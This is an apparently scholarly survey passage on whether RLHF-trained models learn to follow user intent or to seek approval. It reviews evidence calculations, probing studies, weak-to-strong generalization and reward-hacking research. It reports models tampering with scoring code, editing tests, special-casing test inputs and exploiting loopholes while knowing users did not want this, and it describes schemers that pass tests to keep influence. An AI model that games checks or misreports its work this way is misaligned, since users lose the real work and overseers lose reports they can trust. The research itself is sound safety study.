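A small calculation shows how strongly a few systematic mistakes can count against the hypothesis that training rewards intent-following. It uses 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and two hypotheses about which answer earns the reward. The intent hypothesis predicts that raters choose the answer that better serves what the user meant, and the approval hypothesis predicts that they choose the one that appeals to them more. Each hypothesis gives its predicted choice a probability of 90%.

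The two predict the same choice in 9,800 cases, which therefore provide no evidence either way. In the other 200, raters always choose the more appealing answer. The approval hypothesis gave each of these choices a probability of 0.9 and the intent hypothesis gave it 0.1, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of approval by nine. Together they provide

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{intent})} = 200\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 439\ \text{nats} \approx 634\ \text{bits}$$

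A bit of evidence doubles the odds, and a nat multiplies them by about 2.72. If a learner started with odds of a billion to one in favor of intent, that would be an advantage of about 30 bits, which ten of the 200 comparisons would cancel.

Random mistakes have no such effect. If raters chose at random in those 200 cases, about half of their choices would favour each hypothesis and the evidence would cancel out on average. Luck would typically leave a balance of about 31 nats, which would be as likely to favour intent as approval. In general, if raters choose the more appealing answer in a fraction *f* of the cases, the expected evidence for approval is

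$$200\,(2f-1)\ln 9$$

At 60%, this is 88 nats, or 127 bits. Training can therefore strongly favor approval over intent-following even if raters aren't fooled every time, as long as they lean consistently in one direction.

If experts check and correct all 200 disputed comparisons, the corrected choices provide 634 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the reward goes to whatever appeals to a hurried rater. But a third hypothesis, that the reward goes to whatever appeals to an expert, predicts those choices as well as intent does. This example puts numbers on Cotra's objection to better raters. The data can favour intent over the third hypothesis only if they include cases that would fool the experts but are still labelled correctly.

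A preference for simple hypotheses could offset some of the evidence against intent. If a learner halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit in its description, intent survives the original data as long as describing what raters like takes at least 634 bits more than describing what users mean. That is about 79 characters of text at eight bits per character, and a list of the raters' blind spots could easily be longer. But a model that can already predict what people find convincing needs only a short instruction to use that prediction, not the list. A preference for simplicity therefore favors intent mainly in models that do not yet understand their raters well.

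### Why gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The calculation describes an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis at once and reaches the same conclusion whatever order the data come in. Gradient descent keeps a single set of parameters, changes it a little at a time, and stops after a limited number of steps. What a model learns first can affect what it learns next. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns only from answers it gives, so a trick it never tries is never rewarded, however high the reward would have been.

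The experiment by Baines and colleagues with dispatchers of trading ships shows how far real training can depart from ideal Bayesian learning. If each motive assigned 90% probability to the choice it favoured, the 164 examples favouring the opposite motive would provide about 360 nats of evidence, enough to overturn all but an extremely strong initial preference. The charter model mostly switched, but the profit model still chose profit in nearly half of the new cases.

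There is a real mathematical connection, however. In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the reward minus the penalty for drifting has an exact optimum, leaving aside the added pretraining:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*\* is the best possible model, and *Z*(*x*) makes its probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the model trained only to imitate demonstrations as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) studies the special case in which such an update is exactly Bayesian, because the signal that causes it carries real evidence within one fixed probabilistic model. Even then, the result is a probability for each answer, and two models whose probabilities match on every training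 answer could have different motives.

### Which motives training strengthens

The Bayesian comparison is still useful as a rough guide, which is how Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a motive as a part of the model's computation that favours actions expected to lead to some result. Training strengthens the motives behind rewarded actions. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. If one test is wrong, an agent motivated only to write correct code loses a point, so that motive does not earn the most reward.

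Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn a model the maximum reward in training. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself or something closely tied to it. A schemer wants something it can get only if developers deploy it, and earns reward so that they will. A patchwork of narrow habits, such as passing every test and flattering the reward model, could also do this if training contains only a few kinds of reward. A single general motive has the advantage in unfamiliar situations, where no habit yet fits. Training may also strengthen it more because it is useful in more situations.

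But a model may not end up with the motive that gets the most reward. In Bayesian terms, Mallen and Shlegeris advise predicting a random draw from the posterior, not the hypothesis that gained most from the evidence. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some tricks that would have got more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. Cotra asked to see similar failures, although she wanted researchers to predict them in advance. Intended motives may also start with a high prior, because human writing and the developers' specifications make them prominent.

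Developers can also reduce the number of cases in which following intent earns less reward. They can correct the reward, or they can change the instructions to match it, which is called inoculation prompting. For example, if developers know the tests are faulty, they can tell the model during training that any way of passing them is acceptable. A model that exploits a faulty test is then doing what it was asked, so an intent-following model earns as much reward as an approval-seeking one, but no more, as in Cotra's best case. In the numerical example, this would remove some of the 200 disagreements without raters becoming more careful.

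Developers also test models before release, which bears on the disagreement between Ngo and Christiano. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that removing every model that accepts could leave one that declines in order to keep its influence. An intent-following model would also decline, so the test can't distinguish the two. This supports Christiano's worry, but the test can still expose the simpler kind of approval-seeking, as Ngo expected expensive checks to do.

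*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured whether reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to what they believe earns reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned, for example, that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, prefers one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop, and that the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers the other. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared the copies' code to see whose preference they followed.

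Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the invented documents set the user against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU regulation, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over training. The models had therefore not simply become more responsive to any authority. This fits Christiano's expectation that models learn to respond to the process that scores them, and is compatible with Ngo's view that approval-seeking comes less naturally early on. However, the researchers used a part of o3's training that focused on ability and left out safety training, and safety training might have strengthened other motives.

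Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that misaligned behaviour in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that selection by reward might not be the main influence on future models, which may also change their goals by reflecting on them or pick up goals from one another, as people do from their culture.

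### Correct ratings can still reward appearances

Cotra's argument starts from mistaken ratings, but a mathematical result suggests that some of the problem would remain without them. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026) reports a proof about RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Under certain assumptions, including that training changes the model only moderately, the model learns to favor every feature that correlates with good answers in the training data, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

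The first step of training shows how this can happen. Imagine that in every comparison the rater correctly chooses the answer that serves the user better. In 80% of them that answer is also the more polished one, and in 80% it is also the one that agrees more with the user. Score each feature +1 when the chosen answer has more of it and −1 when the rejected answer does. If the weights all start at zero, the first step of gradient descent on the comparison loss changes each in proportion to its feature's average score:

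| Feature | Average score | Weight after the first step, with a step size of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user better | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| More polished | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 |

The model now scores a useful answer at 0.5 and a more polished, more agreeable but less useful one at 0.6, so it picks the worse answer, although no rater ever did. Further training with enough varied comparisons could correct this particular mistake, but the proof implies that the weight on features like polish and agreeableness does not disappear when the model stays close to where it started.

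The proposed remedy is to add pairs of equally good answers to the training data and choose at random which one to label as better. If the answers differ only in polish, a model that gives weight to polish will confidently predict the label and be wrong half the time. Training then pushes that weight back towards zero. In the researchers' experiments, adding these pairs made models rely less on irrelevant features and improved their behaviour on new kinds of input. To use the method against approval-seeking, developers would need to know that two answers serve the user equally well, which is difficult when raters can't judge the work.

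### Where intent-following fits in a forecast

If training gives weight to several things at once, a model may learn more than one goal. The *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) allows for this. It considers six hypotheses about the goals of Agent-3, an imagined future system that can do the work of a human research engineer. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Each person's probabilities can add up to more than 100%, because more than one kind of goal may feature prominently.

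| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland | An example of such a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% | Following users' intent because the specification calls for it |
| What developers intended, where the specification differs | 15% | 30% | 40% | Following users' intent where the specification's wording fails to require it |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% | Following users' intent without the limits on harm |
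| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% | Approval-seeking |
| Things that went along with reward | 50% | 80% | 50% | Completing tasks, whether or not the user still wants them |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% | Doing what is best, after reasoning about morality |

The table has no row for intent-following because the forecast's "intended goals" are the goals developers intend for the model, not what a user means by a request. As the examples in the last column show, following users' intent could fall under any of the first three hypotheses, depending on what the developers wrote and wanted. Adding the forecasters' estimates for those rows therefore does not give an estimate for intent-following.

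The forecasters disagree most about reward. Kokotajlo is ten times as confident as Larsen that it will feature prominently. Kokotajlo relies on Cotra's argument, but the forecast also lists objections to it. Conflicts between the specification and the reward may be too rare for a limited amount of training to matter. Most people are not obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. Developers could also set traps that offer a large reward for breaking the specification.

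All three gave at least 80% to a compromise in which the system pursues different goals in different situations. For example, it might follow the specification where the text is explicit and seek reward everywhere else. Such an assistant could do exactly what users mean on plain requests and aim for approval on vague ones, where a rater would find it harder to show that it had misunderstood.

Training could also preserve a model's goal but change what the model thinks the goal requires. Kokotajlo gives the example of a system that still values honesty but comes to count misleading truths as honest. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar possibility for intent. Suppose training repeatedly rewards a coding model for writing a special case to get past a faulty test. The model might come to aim for high scores, or it might still aim to do what its developers want but wrongly believe that they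 want special cases. The second model would still be following intent *de dicto*. If the developers convinced both models that they had never wanted special cases, the second would stop writing them, but the first would stop only if it expected that to score better.

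## Evidence that models grasp intent and carry it to new tasks

To follow intent, a model must contain information about what the user wants, use that information in its answer, and keep doing so on tasks unlike those it trained on. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It may detect that a user wants congratulations and criticize their work anyway, or it may serve users well on everyday questions but badly on a long program.

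Evidence that a model understands what users mean is also consistent with the model seeking approval, because a model that aims for high ratings has to work out what raters think the user wanted. Few experiments on understanding or transfer can distinguish this aim from the aim of doing what the user meant, since few include cases where raters would prefer something else.

### Reading intent from a model's internal activity

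Someone who tells an assistant about a birdhouse they just finished may want praise or criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models' internal activity differs between these cases. Each of 120 messages ended by presenting a finished object and saying that it worked. An earlier sentence showed what the sender wanted, for example by expressing pride in the object or asking for blunt criticism. The ending was identical in both versions.

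Kwon recorded each model's activity just before it would have begun its reply, then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from this activity which response the sender wanted. Each intent had eight phrasings, and the probe was tested only on phrasings left out of its training. Language models process text in a series of layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier using only the message's words scored 48%, no better than guessing. The rise through the layers suggests that the model infers the intent as it processes the message.

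The probe also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. Together, the six models came from four families. For two of them, Kwon also tested the base checkpoint, the model as it was after pretraining, and the probe scored 99% in both. Those two models had therefore learned to distinguish the intents before anyone rated their answers. This supports Carlsmith's point that models understand early on what people mean.

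The probe might have detected something other than intent, such as whether the message contained an instruction, since senders who wanted criticism gave one and proud senders only made a remark. So Kwon wrote a version in which the proud senders also gave instructions, such as asking the model to just celebrate with them. The probe still scored at least 95% at the best layer tested in each of four models, compared with 69% for the classifier that used only words.

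In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference. An object might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests the sender wants it appreciated, or part of a portfolio, which suggests the sender wants it checked. The probe scored 87–95% across the six models, compared with 65% from the words alone. But birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe may have been detecting warmth. When Kwon trained the probe only on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence that models infer unstated wishes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they register stated ones.

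### Whether the intent affects the reply

The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models, but three of them often offered feedback to senders who only wanted recognition. Kwon then tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activity at one layer while it writes. Kwon took the pattern from a probe's weights, so adding it pushed the activity towards what the probe classified as wanting recognition. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the object without offering feedback, for 60 senders who wanted recognition.

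| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon scored the replies with an automatic search for phrases that offer feedback. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model. By majority vote, they found a similar rise for senders who wanted recognition, from 71% to 100%.

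Several checks suggest the particular pattern matters. In the two smaller Qwen models, Kwon tried 48 random patterns of the same strength, and none changed behaviour as much. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was just as large after Kwon removed the first sentence of every reply, so steering did more than make the model open with congratulations. For two models, Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and found a similar improvement on the other half. For the other four, Kwon chose the layer using the same messages that measured the effect, which may make the effect look larger than it is.

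However, steering did not make the models better at giving each sender what they wanted. When Kwon applied the same pattern to senders who had asked for blunt criticism, the share who received any feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The steered Qwen models behaved as if almost everyone wanted recognition. The experiment therefore shows that something close to the model's representation of intent can drive its replies, but a model that always responded to that representation would criticize the people who asked for criticism.

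Plain instructions worked nearly as well. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%. A vague suggestion to consider what the sender was looking for lowered it to 45%, perhaps because the model took it as encouragement to help. So the model could hold back its feedback, but often didn't by default.

The experiment doesn't show why the models offer suggestions. Raters who compare two replies may prefer the one with useful suggestions, since they didn't build the birdhouse and won't be hurt by criticism of it. A model that seeks approval would then offer suggestions even if it had recognized that the sender wanted none. But most people who show an assistant their work probably do want comments, and a model could learn from them to offer comments without aiming at approval. Separating these explanations would require comparing the models' replies with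 what their raters rewarded.

The models are small, the study has a single author, and most of the evidence about behaviour comes from one contrast. Kwon also tested senders who described a problem and wanted either to be heard or to have it solved, without saying which. The probe identified what they wanted 71–86% of the time, but in the two models where Kwon tested steering, random patterns changed the replies about as much as the learned one. The replies were also short, and in longer ones the steered Qwen2.5-3B drifted back to giving feedback.

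### Responding to the wish and ignoring the wording

In the numerical tests by Kunievsky and Evans, the larger models responded more both to changes of intent and to changes of wording, which makes it hard to tell whether they were better overall. The researchers therefore combined the two effects in an index. If *S* is the share of variation in a model's answers that comes from intent, and *A* is the share that comes from phrasing, then

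$$M = \frac{S}{S+A} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = \frac{2MS}{M+S}$$

Suppose a small model has *S* = 0.20 and *A* = 0.05. Its *M* is 0.80, meaning that intent accounts for 80% of the variation that the prompts explain, but the model barely responds to either, and its index is 0.32. A larger model with *S* = 0.50 and *A* = 0.25 has a lower *M*, at 0.67, but a higher index, at 0.57. These numbers are invented, but in the real results the two smallest models also scored higher than the larger ones on *M* and lower on the index.

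Size helped less among the larger models. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored nearly as well as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, which Kunievsky and Evans think may reflect differences in how the two companies trained their models. Phrasing affected answers about social planning more than answers about health, transport or personal finance.

These results are weak evidence about whether the models were seeking approval. A rater would normally want the same answer to two versions of one question, so a model seeking approval would have as much reason to ignore differences in wording as one following intent.

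### French, code and implied answers

InstructGPT provided some of the earliest evidence that models can follow instructions on new kinds of task. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of its training data was in English, and only a small part of it involved code. But when they asked it in French for a story about a frog, it wrote one, whereas GPT-3 had responded to the same request with more story assignments. InstructGPT also answered a question about the purpose of a list in a short program, though its answer was not quite correct.

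GPT-3 had already learned French and programming from its pretraining text, so only the tendency to carry out requests seems to have transferred. The evidence is thin, because Ouyang and colleagues picked a few prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't count how often it occurred. They also noted that InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. Any rater who read French would have preferred InstructGPT's story to GPT-3's further writing assignments, so that example fits approval-seeking equally well.

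In 2023, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, by Ruis, Khan and colleagues, tested this more systematically. It gave models exchanges such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves", and asked whether the reply meant yes or no. Base models did little better than chance, and so did models fine-tuned on conversations or on collections of standard tests. Models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example, as InstructGPT was, did much better.

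By comparison, Kwon's base checkpoints already distinguished what senders wanted. The models and tasks were different, but the results are compatible with a model getting most of the information from pretraining and learning to use it in later training. Here too, raters presumably prefer answers that address the implied meaning.

### What reward models learn from clear examples

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) measured transfer on a much larger scale in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of datasets. The reward model had to choose which of two answers followed an instruction better, so guessing would score 50%. In most of the data, one answer was clearly appropriate and the other clearly wasn't. The standard was looser than matching the user's intent, since an answer only had to reliably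 avoid egregiously violating the instruction on any commonsense reading.

LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time after training on Python programming problems. When trained instead on easy visual puzzles, it scored about 75% on much harder ones. It may have learned to recognize when an answer does what the instruction asks.

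The researchers then designed tests in which following the instruction conflicted with other qualities that good answers usually have. In one kind of test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward model often favoured the answer in capitals. The table compares LLaMA-30B's accuracy on several such tests with the accuracy it could reach after suitable training for each test.

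| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Python code | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Python code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Visual puzzles | Problems that invite a typical human reasoning error | 13% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions in which the user has made a mistake | 94% | 97% |

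The reward model plainly could have made the right choices, but it hadn't learned to from correct examples in another subject. Its failures don't look much like approval-seeking, because a rater who had just forbidden capital letters would not be impressed by an answer in capitals. Mistaken ratings can't explain them either, because the labels were nearly always clear. The failures are closer to what happened in CoinRun, where the agent learned something else that had coincided with reward.

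Clymer and colleagues suspect that the reward model favoured answers that resemble what a person on the internet might write. For example, someone offered $100 for using capital letters might well use them. Across the test examples, LLaMA-30B chose the correct answer only 66% of the time, but 70% of the time it chose the answer to which the original text-predicting model assigned a higher probability. The researchers checked whether LLaMA-30B had learned from the training examples that probable answers are good, and found only weak support for this.

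Larger models transferred better to unfamiliar subjects, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes. Better data sometimes helped a great deal. Replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples like those in the test completely changed the outcome in most of the cases examined. But when the good answers in training were always the shorter ones, the reward model still preferred short answers even after 10% of the examples showed that a longer one could be better.

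The researchers also tried methods that read the answer from a model's internal activity, much as Kwon's probe did. The best of these did better on average than ordinary fine-tuning, but it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 hardest tests. LLaMA-30B is an old model, and an assistant might not learn the same shortcuts as a reward model. Still, a model may score 84% on an unfamiliar subject without having learned to follow instructions.

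### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

People could check every answer in those tests. To study work that people can't check, OpenAI put a small model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels to show how well the student could have done. The measure of success was the fraction of the performance gap that the student recovered:

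$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only predicted what the teacher would say, like the human simulator in the thought experiment about the diamond and the vault, would recover none of it. So where the correct answers are facts rather than opinions, this experiment comes closer than the others to separating learning the task from learning what the teacher approves of.

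On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was not much weaker than they were, but close to nothing with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

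That last result is the closest to human feedback training, but even complete success would not have shown that the student followed intent, because the "correct" labels were human raters' choices. Recovering the whole gap would have shown only that the student could predict raters' preferences very well.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when a teacher was much weaker than its student, the student's answers often improved at first and then got worse with more training. Burns and colleagues would expect students to imitate their teachers perfectly if they had unlimited data. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to learn them.

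The researchers reduced this copying by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own judgment:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

Training minimizes *L*. The cross-entropy, CE, penalizes disagreement, *f* is the student's prediction, *f_w* is the teacher's label, and *f̂* is the student's prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. The weight *α* rose to 0.75 for the largest students. On the language tasks, training with this loss raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. The method works only if the student's judgment is better than the teacher's labels, which is plausible when the student has already learned the subject in pretraining.

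As in Kwon's experiment, the students also contained more information than their answers showed. On some of the language tasks, the researchers trained a student on the teacher's labels, then used correct labels to fit a probe to the student's internal activity. The probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the student.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why humans might be less successful teachers than small models. First, future models will have had a lot of practice predicting what people say, while GPT-4 had none predicting a small model, so they could find their teacher much easier to imitate. Second, GPT-4 may have seen questions like those in the language tasks during pretraining, but nobody has written out examples of work beyond human ability. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models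 improved on average, but not on hard puzzles.

### Weaker teachers since 2023

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, supports two of these observations. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors and concludes that a good student needs a reasonably accurate teacher whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The student should also stop training before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

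By 2026, AI agents had found much better ways to train the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and found a method that recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this method also recovered 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, while the agents' second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

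One of the agents' other methods, which recovered 78%, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It starts from the student's own opinion of an example and updates it on the teacher's label using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 20%, the teacher chooses A, and the teacher is right 70% of the time on examples of this sort. Then

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

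The student trains on this corrected figure, which still favours the other answer. If the teacher were right 95% of the time, the probability would be 0.83 and would favour the teacher's choice. The method resembles Lang and Forré's proposal to interpret feedback in light of the evaluator's errors, but it estimates the teacher's errors from the data.

The 97% result doesn't show that the problem is solved for human teachers. The student had only 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the same method to a dataset of helpfulness preferences, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out the model's own opinions, and they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

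The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a scoring program that had the correct labels. Developers would have no such program for work that nobody can judge, so they would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it carried over. Some agents found ways to score well that didn't involve the teacher, such as choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

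In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such gains carry over. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small Llama or Qwen model on one dataset, then used it to teach a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the larger model on held-out examples from the same dataset and on other datasets that covered the same trait, helpfulness or harmlessness.

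With the standard method, students came within about 1 percentage point of the ceiling on their own dataset but averaged 6.4 points below it on the others. The teacher's errors caused 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the other 5.2 would have remained even if the students had trained on correct labels. For these models, moving to a different set of preferences was a bigger obstacle than having a weak teacher.

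Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset was overwriting useful general knowledge from pretraining, so they added a penalty that keeps the student's internal activity close to that of the original pretrained model. This is sensible if models learn to recognize what people want during pretraining, as Kwon's base checkpoints suggest. On one unfamiliar dataset, the penalty increased a Llama student's lead over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. But the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets fell only from 6.4 to 5.5 points, and one Qwen student remained worse than its teacher on one of them.

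It is hard to know how much of that shortfall is a failure to follow intent, because the datasets differ in their prompts, in the style of the answers and in what they treat as a good answer. A student scored by a second group's preferences would lose points if it had learned only the first group's tastes, but also if it had learned exactly what users want and the second group had sometimes misjudged what that was.

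## Evidence that models recognize the intent and act against it

A coding agent that rewrites a test so that it always passes gets the score without doing the work. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It tests intent-following more sharply than the experiments on understanding and transfer do, because the high-scoring result is plainly not what the user wanted. Researchers can also check whether the model could tell the difference, by asking it what the user wanted or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the model knew the user didn't want the shortcut and took it anyway, misunderstanding the request can't fully explain its behavior.

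### Exploits that models knew were unwanted

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, catalogued many such cases in 2025. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) report in *ImpossibleBench* that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models cheated in METR's evaluations in increasingly sophisticated ways, such as tampering with a time function to trick the code that scored them. METR detected hacking partly by monitoring the models' chains of thought. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR concluded that the systems were aware that users did not intend this kind of cheating, and cheated anyway.

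METR also tried changing the instructions. The table gives its results, which Rogero (2026) reprints in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Added to the request | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
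| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the work against Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

None of the additions lowered the rate by more than 10 points, though a request to use only intended methods should have helped a great deal if the model had merely been unsure whether shortcuts were allowed. Either the model did not classify its methods as cheating, or the instructions had little influence on it. METR's reading of the chains of thought supports the second explanation. But what a model writes about the user's wishes may not drive its behaviour, just as Kwon's models could register a wish without acting on it.

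Work can pass its tests and still disappoint the user without being a hack. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. An agent could get that result by honestly attempting the task but missing standards that the tests did not cover.

### Tests that honest work cannot pass

Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark that models can pass only by cheating. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for programming tasks from two established collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a test that had expected the answer 4 might now expect 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests required both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the description over the tests and not to modify the tests. For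 SWE-bench, which uses larger programs with many files, they also removed altered tasks that the original solution could still pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short and self-contained, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. A model that sees one odd expected value might guess that it reflects what the user wants, although the old discount figures in the online shop's tests did not. That guess can't excuse cheating on the conflicting tests, because nobody wants a function that returns two different answers for the same input.

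Some of the methods technically complied with the instructions. A model told not to change the tests might write code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected value, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. The code might also return an object defined to be equal to whatever the test compared it with. GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which they had been told not to do.

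Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks than on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop, explain any faulty test and not force the code to pass. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

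The set-up may have encouraged cheating. By default, an agent could submit up to ten times, and after each failure it was shown which tests it had failed. An agent that correctly explained the contradiction would still be told it had failed and given another turn. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a way to flag the task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating evidently depended on their having no accepted way to give up.

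### Loopholes in what the user said

A model can also act against the user's intent without breaking any rule, by choosing an interpretation it knows the user did not mean. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a stock of objects and told them to keep as many as possible and to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". Giving one object satisfies the wording, but someone who asks for "some gold rings" almost certainly wants more than one.

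The researchers separately asked the models whether the user wanted one object or several. Every model except three of the smaller ones answered correctly every time. Llama-3.1-70B had a perfect score, but it handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. It usually did so whether it had ten objects or 10,000, and whatever they were worth. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the Qwen models tended to give more than one.

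In another experiment, the models played a card game with an ambiguous rule of the form "A and B or C". Each rule came in two versions with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most likely of the commercial models to switch to the reading with the higher payoff, though in many cases it did not.

A parallel experiment about tax shows why it matters to ask models what they think was intended. Models again leaned towards the reading that saved their client money, but many thought the government would prefer the client to pay less, sometimes arguing that high rates can reduce revenue. Llama-3.1-70B said only 7% of the time that the government would want the higher payment. By its own account, then, it was usually not acting against the government's intent, even though its behaviour looks like exploiting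 a loophole.

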